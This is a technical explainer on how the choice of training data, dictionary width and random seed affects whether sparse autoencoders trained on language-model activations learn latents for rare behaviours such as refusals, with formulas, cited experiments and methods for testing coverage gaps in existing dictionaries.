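# Choosing Training Data for Sparse Autoencoders to Capture Rare Behaviors

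## Sparse dictionaries and the data they are trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a language model. It rewrites that state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, which is why an SAE is also called a dictionary. Many of the directions have a meaning that people can recognize, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers use dictionaries to find out which concepts are active when a model answers or refuses a question, and sometimes to change its behavior by strengthening or weakening a direction. A dictionary learns only from the text that researchers run through the model, and ordinary text may contain very little of what they most want to study, such as refusals of harmful requests or a language that few people write online.

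### Activations and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries in the residual stream, the main channel to which every layer adds its output.

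Such a vector is hard to interpret one entry at a time because a single entry can respond to several unrelated concepts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined the 512 neurons of a one-layer model and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores each concept as a direction and stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further ones must overlap with these. The overlap does little harm as long as each concept is present on few tokens, because two overlapping directions are then seldom in use together. But every entry of the vector then takes part in many concepts, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders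 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

Arabic script was rare in the data Bricken and colleagues used, making up 0.13% of the tokens. The neuron that best tracked it responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Their sparse dictionary, however, had a unit for which 81% of the activating tokens were in Arabic script.

Superposition is probably not the only reason single neurons respond to several unrelated contexts. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one context, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training can therefore favor a neuron that responds to multiple contexts even without superposition, which is part of why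 the group stopped trying to build models with interpretable neurons and turned to decomposing activations after training.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}$ with $M$ entries, most of them zero, and the decoder builds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the activation from that list:

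$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each of the $M$ units is a latent. Its direction is $\mathbf{d}_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, and its strength on a given token is $f_i(\mathbf{x})$. Many papers call these units "features", but *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" to distinguish the learned unit from the concept the model represents. The distinction matters here because a model can represent a concept for which the dictionary has no latent.

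Training adjusts the weights so as to minimize a loss with two terms, averaged over all the training activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the number or strength of the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the penalty counts active latents and $\lambda$ is 0.3, activating a latent on a token lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error there by more than 0.3.

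The three common kinds of dictionary differ in the function $\sigma$ and the penalty $S$. A ReLU dictionary sets negative encoder values to zero and penalizes the summed strength of the latents (the L1 penalty). A TopK dictionary keeps the $k$ largest values on each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU dictionary learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and penalizes the number of active latents.

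A threshold can remove weak false activations without shrinking true ones. Suppose the encoder gives 3.0 when a concept is present and 0.4 when it is absent. ReLU passes the false 0.4 through. Lowering the encoder's bias by 0.4 removes it but also shrinks the true value to 2.6, whereas a threshold of 0.5 gives exactly 0 and 3.0. The L1 penalty causes a similar shrinkage because it grows with activation strength. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Jumping Ahead* and found that on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU dictionaries rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK ones with the same number of active latents. The count of active latents gives no gradient for adjusting the threshold, so they had to estimate one from the values close to it. In all three designs, the loss is still an average over the training activations, so a rare concept has little effect on it.

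### One training run, from text to latents

Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, and described its procedure in enough detail to follow step by step.

They drew their text from the same distribution as the pretraining text of the first Gemma models. The training mix, meaning the proportions of the different sources, is the largest data choice. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on text that resembled parts of the model's pretraining data and contained no conversations in its chat format. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes dictionaries trained only on medical questions and answers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, took user prompts from two public collections and had the Gemma 3 chat models write the responses,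 which are called rollouts.

The next step is to decide how long each passage should be and run the model over the text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used passages of 64 tokens on OpenAI's models, and the medical dictionaries used 1,024. A behavior that appears only late in a long conversation cannot occur in a 64-token passage, however well the text is chosen.

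The third step is to choose which tokens to use and store their activations from one layer. Lieberum and colleagues left out the special markers for padding and for the start and end of a text, while Bricken and colleagues sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages. Eight billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole *Gemma Scope* project saved about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days costs at least ten times less than recomputing them once. A smaller project can avoid disk storage, as the medical one did, by holding about 30,000 passages in memory and refilling the buffer whenever it is half empty. Disk storage makes it easier to try several training mixes, because the activations from ordinary text can be reused and only the added text has to go through the model.

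The next step is to shuffle the activations, because neighboring tokens come from the same passage and resemble one another. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in buckets of about a million activations. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would help little, but did not test this. The guess is less safe when a small special source is kept in its own files, because a bucket could contain only activations from that source or none from it.

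Lieberum and colleagues first rescaled the activations to a common size, so that the same $\lambda$ would work at different layers, then trained the dictionaries in batches of 4,096. They used 4 billion activations for dictionaries with about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for those with about a million. Research projects can use far less data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses at most 500 million training tokens from Gemma 2 2B, with separate documents for training and validation. That separation is easy to neglect with a small collection of rare examples, but without it the dictionary's score comes from text it was trained on.

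Last, the researchers interpret the latents. They search a body of text for the passages on which each latent is strongest (Templeton and colleagues used the top 20), and a person or another language model writes a description. Cunningham and colleagues scored such descriptions by asking a language model to predict the latent's strength on further text from the description alone. The choice of text matters because the examples can only come from the text that is searched. One latent in Sonnet's dictionary was active on a wide range of prompts in the chat format, but its strongest examples were dialogue and mentions of assistants because the searched text contained no chat transcripts. The strongest examples can also make a latent look more specific than it is. For the Arabic latent, 98% of the tokens were Arabic where its strength exceeded 5, but only 25% were Arabic where it was barely active.

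### The usual measurements

**L0** is the average number of latents active on a token. If three tokens activate 40, 60 and 80 latents, L0 is 60. L0 was below 300 for Sonnet's dictionaries, the largest of which has about 34 million latents.

**Explained variance** is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction accounts for. It is calculated by comparing the dictionary's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the dictionary's error is 10 and the error from guessing the average is 50, the explained variance is 80%. Papers often report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained, which here is 0.2.

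**Added loss** is the rise in the model's next-token error when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. If the error goes from 2.00 to 2.15, the added loss is 0.15. The same added loss can seem small or large depending on how it is measured. When Gao and colleagues put the output of a 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss by a common measure that uses deleting the activation as the baseline. But with the dictionary's output in place, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

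These three figures are averages over evaluation text, usually of the same kind as the training text. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. A behavior that occupies one token in 100,000 would account for about 21 of these, and a dictionary could fail on all 21 with no visible change in its scores.

A **dead latent** is one that has stopped activating, which by common convention means that it did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the latents in Sonnet's 34-million-latent dictionary were dead, leaving some 12 million active. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Bricken and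 colleagues instead reset dead latents to point toward inputs that the dictionary reconstructed poorly. Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the text used to test it. For example, a latent for Icelandic would look dead on 10 million tokens of English.

**Feature splitting** occurs when a larger dictionary divides one concept among several narrower latents. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the dictionary with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. Larger dictionaries can also add concepts that smaller ones lack. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, but the same neighborhood of the smallest had no counterpart. More latents on a topic may therefore mean either finer division or new coverage.

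### Chat models, refusals and a gap

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained to predict the next token. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, and often to decline some of them.

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests, at a chosen layer:

$$\mathbf{r} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{harmless})$$

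Computing $\mathbf{r}$ requires two lists of requests but no dictionary, so it offers an independent check on whether a dictionary has latents for refusing. However, $\mathbf{r}$ also includes any other difference between the lists. If the harmful requests are all about drugs and the harmless ones about cooking, part of $\mathbf{r}$ reflects the difference between those topics. The method can also be weak with only a few examples. Templeton and colleagues built directions for several concepts by the same kind of subtraction and could not interpret any of them from the text that activated them most, though they did not draw conclusions about larger samples from this.

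Sonnet's dictionaries contained a latent relevant to refusals, even though their training data included no chat transcripts. When a user asked how to synthesize methamphetamine and the model began its reply with "I", the latent that contributed most to the next word, "cannot", was a general one for harm, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) looked for latents specific to bioweapons and found few, even in the dictionary with 34 million latents. The most relevant biology latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things such as bombs and recreational drugs.

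A coverage gap is a concept that the model represents but for which the dictionary has no adequate latent. Anthropic reported, as a preliminary observation on a par with remarks at a lab meeting, that a latent for modifying pathogens appeared after the team added synthetic text about bioweapons to the dictionary's training data. The model had not changed, so its activations probably already contained the information that this latent picks out.

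## How often a concept must appear to get its own latent

Researchers fix the number of latents before training starts, and a large model probably represents many more concepts than that. Which concepts get a latent depends on how much each latent would lower the training loss, which depends heavily on how often the concept occurs in the training mix. This is why training the autoencoder on text about bioweapons could produce a latent for modifying pathogens even though the model itself had not changed.

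### The gain from one more latent

Take a dictionary with a penalty λ for each active latent. Suppose a concept is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the existing latents leave part of the activation on those tokens unexplained. Assume that this part always has the same direction and the same length $r$. Without a latent of its own, the concept adds $r^2$ to the squared error on each of those tokens. A latent with the right direction and strength $r$ removes that error at a cost of λ, and it stays at zero everywhere else. Averaged over all tokens, the loss falls by

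$$G = p\,(r^2 - \lambda)$$

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives this gain for the case $r = 1$. Under an L1 penalty, shrinkage lowers the best strength to $r - \lambda/2$, and the gain becomes $p\,(r - \lambda/2)^2$ as long as $r$ exceeds $\lambda/2$.

A separate latent lowers the loss if $r^2$ is above λ and raises it if $r^2$ is below λ, however common or rare the concept is. With unlimited latents and training data, every concept with $r^2$ above λ would therefore get its own latent. Frequency matters because latents are limited. With $M$ of them, the loss is lowest when they go to the $M$ concepts with the largest gains. For example, if λ is 0.3, a concept with $r^2 = 0.5$ that appears on one token in 1,000 has a gain of 0.0002. A concept that appears on one token in 10 million has a gain of about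 0.0000005, some 400 times less, even if its $r^2$ is ten times larger.

The $p$ in the formula is the frequency in the training mix. If a special corpus makes up a share $w$ of the mix, then

$$p_{mix} = (1 - w)\,p_{ordinary} + w\,p_{special}$$

To get a latent for a rare behavior, one can therefore raise $p$ by changing the training data mix, or raise $M$ by training a wider dictionary. Researchers have also changed the loss to give rare examples more weight.

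### Where the formula fails

The formula is based on the assumptions that the directions of different concepts are perpendicular and that each latent responds to only one concept. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both. Because directions overlap, latents for other concepts may already reconstruct much of a rare one. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1, and a latent that is active on the same tokens has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it (identical directions have a similarity of 1). The unexplained part then has $r^2 = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so with the penalty λ at 0.3, a separate latent would raise the loss. If the other latents stayed the same, more examples of the concept would not help, but a lower penalty would.

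Several latents can also cover a concept together. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York State would be enough to specify New York City. Similarly, general latents for harm, biology and declining a request might account for most of the activation when a model refuses to help with a bioweapon. The reconstruction would be good, but no single latent would track that kind of refusal.

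A concept can also fail to get its own latent because it occurs together with another. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that no dictionary can separate two concepts that are active on exactly the same inputs. Even strong correlation can make it efficient to blend two concepts into one direction, because this saves a latent. If every refusal in an added corpus concerns drugs, the dictionary may learn a latent for refusing drug requests but none for refusing in general. The added text should therefore vary the features that the latent should not capture, such as the topic of the refused request.

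One latent may not be enough to capture a concept, however often the concept appears. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can divide the concept's activations from all others. If other activations surround the concept's, separating it takes several latents in combination, and sometimes no combination works.

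Common concepts can also take more than one latent each. When Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points on a circle, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents, each covering a shorter arc. They then simulated a dictionary with 100 million latents in which the loss for the most common concept fell this slowly and every other concept needed only one latent. The dictionary covered only 3 million concepts because the most common one took most of the latents. They could not establish whether this happens in real models. When the points in the circle experiment also varied in distance from the center, the loss leveled off early, which would leave more latents for rare concepts.

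TopK dictionaries have no λ. A latent for a rare concept must instead be among the $k$ largest on its token, and using it loses whatever the latent it displaces would have contributed. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting loss of otherwise positive latents rank interference. In BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, a rare but strong concept can have an advantage. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) calls this an "activation lottery" and tests it on synthetic data, where some concepts appear on 2% of samples with magnitude 1.0 and others on 20% with magnitude 0.2. The gain formula also favors the rarer concepts, since $0.02 \times 1.0^2$ is larger than $0.20 \times 0.2^2$. But 2% is 200,000 times more frequent than one in 10 million, and no plausible difference in strength would make up for that.

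### Too few examples to learn from

The formula describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not reach. Apart from special measures for dead latents, a latent's direction changes only on tokens where the latent is active, so a rare concept provides few chances to learn it.

In an illustrative run, a sparse autoencoder trains on 400 million tokens in batches of 4,096, and the concept appears on one in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. In a second version of the run, 1% of the mix comes from a special corpus in which the concept appears on one in 1,000 tokens.

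| | Ordinary text only | With 1% special corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the mix | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Occurrences in 400 million tokens | 40 | about 4,000 |
| Batches that contain the concept | about 1 in 2,400 | about 1 in 24 |
| Chance of no occurrence in 10 million tokens | 37% | practically zero |

The 40 occurrences are probably less varied than the number suggests, since a concept that appears once in a passage often appears again, and all 40 might come from a handful of documents. The last row matters because a latent is usually considered dead if it doesn't fire over 10 million tokens. Even a perfect latent for this concept would count as dead in 37% of checks on ordinary text, and a training procedure that resets dead latents could erase it. The check should use the training mix, because even a latent that had learned the concept from the special corpus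 would look dead that often on ordinary text.

Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations well with far less data than their individual latents need to stabilize. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of dictionary on three models, using 5 million to 500 million activations. Reconstructions at 25 or 50 million were about as good as at 500 million. The researchers paired the latents of each smaller run one-to-one with those of the 500-million run, and counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the recovered share was 2% at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU dictionaries on the same model, it rose from 28% at 5 million to 47% at 50 million.

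Pairs with lower similarity could be meaningless. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the small run responded to text about cancer and disease, and its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues did not separate rare concepts from common ones, but their results suggest that a short run's failure to find a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks it, even if the run has a good reconstruction score.

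### Concept frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured the competition for latents most directly. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and estimated how often each occurred by searching for its name in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they ran a short prompt that named it and took the five strongest latents on the last token. Sonnet described each latent, and a person judged whether the concept was specifically the most important part of the description. For example, "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass as a description of a Feynman latent, but "mid-20th century physicists" would fail.

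Elements that are common in the text almost always had a latent, while rare or absent ones did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live latents made the three curves roughly coincide. The live counts below are calculated from the share of dead latents in each dictionary.

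| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents | Frequency near which a concept has an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list every borough.

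The rule agrees with the gain formula if concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. The rarest concept to get a latent in a dictionary with $N$ live latents then has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation.

In the illustrative run, the concept appears on one token in 100,000, so by this rule the dictionary would need about 100,000 live latents for an even chance of giving it its own latent. For a dictionary with 16,000 live latents, the concept would have to appear on about one token in 16,000, which means raising the special corpus from 1% of the mix to about 6%. These figures extrapolate from named things in one model and are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The special corpus also raises the frequency of everything else in it, including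 its topics, formatting and recurring phrases, and these compete for latents too.

The dictionaries' training text resembled Sonnet's pretraining text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the dictionary's data from the effect of its frequency in the model's. A model that has rarely seen an element may represent it only weakly, which makes $r$ small, and oversampling the element in the dictionary's training data would then help less. The latent for modifying pathogens is some evidence that the dictionary's own data matters, and later oversampling experiments test this directly.

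Training a wider autoencoder is the alternative to improving the data, but it takes much more computation. The computation needed for training grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. If each concept needs a fixed number of occurrences, the amount of data must also grow in proportion to the number of latents, as Templeton and colleagues point out. Reaching concepts ten times rarer would then take ten times the latents and ten times the data, or about 100 times the computation. Some of the extra latents are also wasted. The largest Sonnet dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, and some of those divided the concept of San Francisco into eleven parts. However, a wider autoencoder can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a specialized corpus helps only with the concepts it contains.

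Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about width. Under their assumptions, which allow overlapping directions, a dictionary of size $m$ recovers every concept whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all concepts beyond the $m$th most common. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered far more than this guarantees. They also trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one, and more common latents were more likely to have a match. When they used five different text collections, 26% to 59% of the directions matched between any two of them, and these were again mostly the ones common in both. This suggests that changing the training mix will largely preserve the common latents and that most of the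 differences will be among the rare ones. The same percentages have not been shown to hold for token-level activations in a chat model.

### Tests with known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, so some researchers build artificial activations from directions they choose. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, about 20 of them active at a time, and dictionaries with one latent per direction. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries (the last contain smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one) explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. TopK dictionaries recovered nearly all of them when every concept was equally common. When the frequencies varied, all four types captured only the most common concepts.

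These dictionaries had one latent available for every concept, so a shortage of latents cannot explain why the rare concepts were missing. The competition for latents that the formula describes is therefore only part of the problem, and a wider dictionary may not solve the rest. However, the test packs 3,200 concepts into 100 dimensions, a higher ratio than that of latents to dimensions in many real dictionaries, so the failure may be less severe in practice.

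A larger benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso does have fewer latents than concepts. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it has 16,384 known concept directions in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies and frequencies that follow Zipf's law. The dictionaries have 4,096 latents, so at most a quarter of the concepts can have one of their own. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) defines a score called uniqueness that detects duplicate latents. It matches each latent to the closest known concept, then divides the number of different concepts matched by the number of latents. If 4,096 latents match only 2,048 different concepts, uniqueness is 50%. Without this score, a dictionary that assigns several latents to each common concept could look better than it is.

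A latent can have the right decoder direction and still not be active on the right tokens. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of one linear step and one simple nonlinearity cannot always compute the correct strengths, even where a slower method could. Their main synthetic tests are small, with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that dictionaries fully recover known concepts only when extremely few are active at once. Anyone who adds rare examples and finds a decoder direction for the behavior should therefore still test whether the latent responds to new examples of it.

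### Differences that come from the random seed

Two dictionaries trained on identical data can differ if they start from different seeds, the numbers that determine the weights' random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. Only 42% of the latents had a counterpart in the other run under the strict matching criterion that Ghosh and colleagues later adopted. For a dictionary with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

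The most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine runs and the rarest in only one, but the relation was loose, and some latents unique to one run were more active than widely shared ones. Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so any single run probably misses some interpretable concepts by chance. Agreement across seeds fell with wider dictionaries and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

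Comparisons of training mixes have to account for variation between runs. Suppose a latent for some refusal behavior appears in half of all runs, whatever the mix. If a researcher trains one dictionary with added refusals and one without, there is a one-in-four chance that only the first will have the latent, and the researcher may wrongly credit the added data. Training several seeds on each mix and comparing how often the latent appears makes this mistake less likely.

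Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, interpret the differences as less serious. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing unstable latents did little damage to reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them. Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so different seeds seem to have divided one region in different ways.

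This would be good for reconstruction but not necessarily for someone who needs one particular latent, since every run may contain the information without any single latent isolating it. The small effect of removing unstable latents is also an average over ordinary text, and a latent for a rare refusal would look unimportant by that measure too. The result is weak evidence about concepts that occur once in 10 million tokens, because 0.18% is about one token in 560.

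## Testing whether an existing dictionary misses a behavior

Public dictionaries exist for many open models, and testing one takes far less computation than training another. Comparing reconstruction scores requires only text that contains the behavior. Rebuilding a known direction also requires matched examples without the behavior, and training probes requires more labeled examples of both kinds. Another method scores individual inputs by how unfamiliar they are, which helps when nobody yet knows where the dictionary fails. All of these tests should use text that the dictionary was not trained on.

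### Comparing reconstruction scores

The cheapest test is to run two bodies of text through the model, one like the dictionary's own training text and one that contains the behavior, and compare explained variance, L0 and added loss. One pass through the model collects the activations, and another with the reconstruction put in place gives the added loss. Explained variance is

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2}{\text{mean}\,\|\mathbf{m} - \mathbf{x}\|^2}$$

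with $\mathbf{m}$ standing for the average activation on the text being scored. Lower explained variance, higher L0 and higher added loss on the new text all suggest a coverage gap. A TopK dictionary has a fixed L0, so only the other two figures are informative there.

Reconstruction scores can differ between texts for reasons other than a gap in the dictionary. Explained variance depends on how much the activations vary. If the squared error is 10 on both texts, but the activations have a variance of 50 on ordinary text and 25 on a set of very similar refusals, explained variance drops from 80% to 60% although the dictionary is just as accurate. It therefore helps to report the squared error as well. Scores also depend on token position. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, ignored the first 200 tokens of every passage because Lieberum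 and colleagues had found early tokens easier to reconstruct. A collection of short prompts can therefore score better than long web pages regardless of its content.

The test prompts also have to match the training data in format. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a set of preliminary results that Anthropic published in 2024, that the tags marking the human's and the assistant's turns must be used consistently in the data for the model, the dictionary and any classifier. If the model was trained with the tags and the test prompts lack them, the missing tags alone may explain a poor result.

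Averages can also hide a gap when the behavior is fairly common in the evaluation text. If the behavior occupies 1% of tokens, and the dictionary explains 40% of the variance on those tokens and 80% on the rest, the overall figure is still 79.6%, assuming equal variance in both groups. Researchers should therefore also compare individual token positions, such as the last token of a harmful request and the first token of the reply, with the same positions in harmless conversations.

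A large error on those tokens does not prove that a latent is missing, because some tokens are hard for every dictionary. Engels and colleagues took pairs of dictionaries of different widths for Gemma 2 9B and fitted a single multiplier $c$ to predict the squared error of the wider one from that of the narrower one:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{wide}\|^2 \approx c\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{narrow}\|^2$$

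The prediction was good, so the wider dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as the narrower ones. If a model has dictionaries of several widths, their errors can be compared on the behavior's tokens. If the error falls much more than $c$ predicts, the wider dictionary probably has latents for those tokens that the narrower one lacks.

Explained variance can look good for another reason. Many models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the vector at a few token positions. They can place most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured its share, $w_1$, at 70% to 99.9% in the middle layers of ten models. The unexplained fraction of the variance (FVU) is then a weighted average of the error along that direction and the error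 on everything else, which they call content:

$$FVU_{total} = w_1\,FVU_{PC1} + (1 - w_1)\,FVU_{content}$$

Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the total error understates the content error (the error outside that direction) by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$, where $w_1$ is the direction's share of the variance. If the direction holds 99% of the variance and the dictionary misses 30% of the rest, the total error is only 0.3%. Dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the content variance. They were small and trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so the 33% may not be typical. The effect also appears in the public *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries, where the content error is about 2.1 times the total error.

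The remedy is to find the dominant direction on ordinary text, remove it from both $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and compute explained variance on what remains. Leaving out the first token of each passage is simpler but works only for some models. It cut the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A good score on the content variance is weak evidence that a dictionary has the right latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a synthetic test in which dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance while missing most of the known concepts. The paper also tested dictionaries trained on real activations, with each decoder direction forced to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. These explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for normal dictionaries. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct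 activations fairly well with directions it has barely learned, so one that passes this test still needs further checks.

### Rebuilding a known direction

Researchers can ask a more specific question if they already know a direction that matters for the behavior, such as the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$. They run the harmful and harmless requests through the model, pass each activation through the dictionary, and subtract the averages of the reconstructions:

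$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \text{mean}(\hat{\mathbf{x}} \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\hat{\mathbf{x}} \mid \text{harmless})$$

The cosine similarity between $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ measures how closely their directions match, and the relative error, $\|\mathbf{r} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\|^2 / \|\mathbf{r}\|^2$, also takes their lengths into account. If the dictionary returns exactly half of $\mathbf{r}$, the cosine is 1 but the relative error is 0.25. If the cosine is 0.7, even the best rescaling of $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ leaves $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51%, of the squared length of $\mathbf{r}$ missing.

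The next step is to count how many latents it takes to rebuild the direction. The decoder's constant term $\mathbf{b}_{dec}$ cancels in the subtraction, so

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_i \delta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \delta_i = \text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{harmless})$$

With decoder directions scaled to length 1, the latents with the largest $|\delta_i|$ contribute most. One takes the top $k$, chooses new coefficients $c_i$ by least squares, and records the remaining error:

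$$E(k) = \min_{c_1,\dots,c_k} \frac{\|\mathbf{r} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\|^2}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}$$

If $E(1)$, the error from reconstructing $\mathbf{r}$ with one latent, is small, that latent nearly matches the direction. If the error falls slowly over dozens of latents, the dictionary either lacks the concept or splits it among many latents. Only small values of $k$ are informative, because in a model with 2,304-dimensional activations, any 2,304 linearly independent directions can reconstruct $\mathbf{r}$ exactly. On one small chat model, a dictionary trained on chat transcripts needed far fewer latents to reconstruct the refusal direction than one trained on web text.

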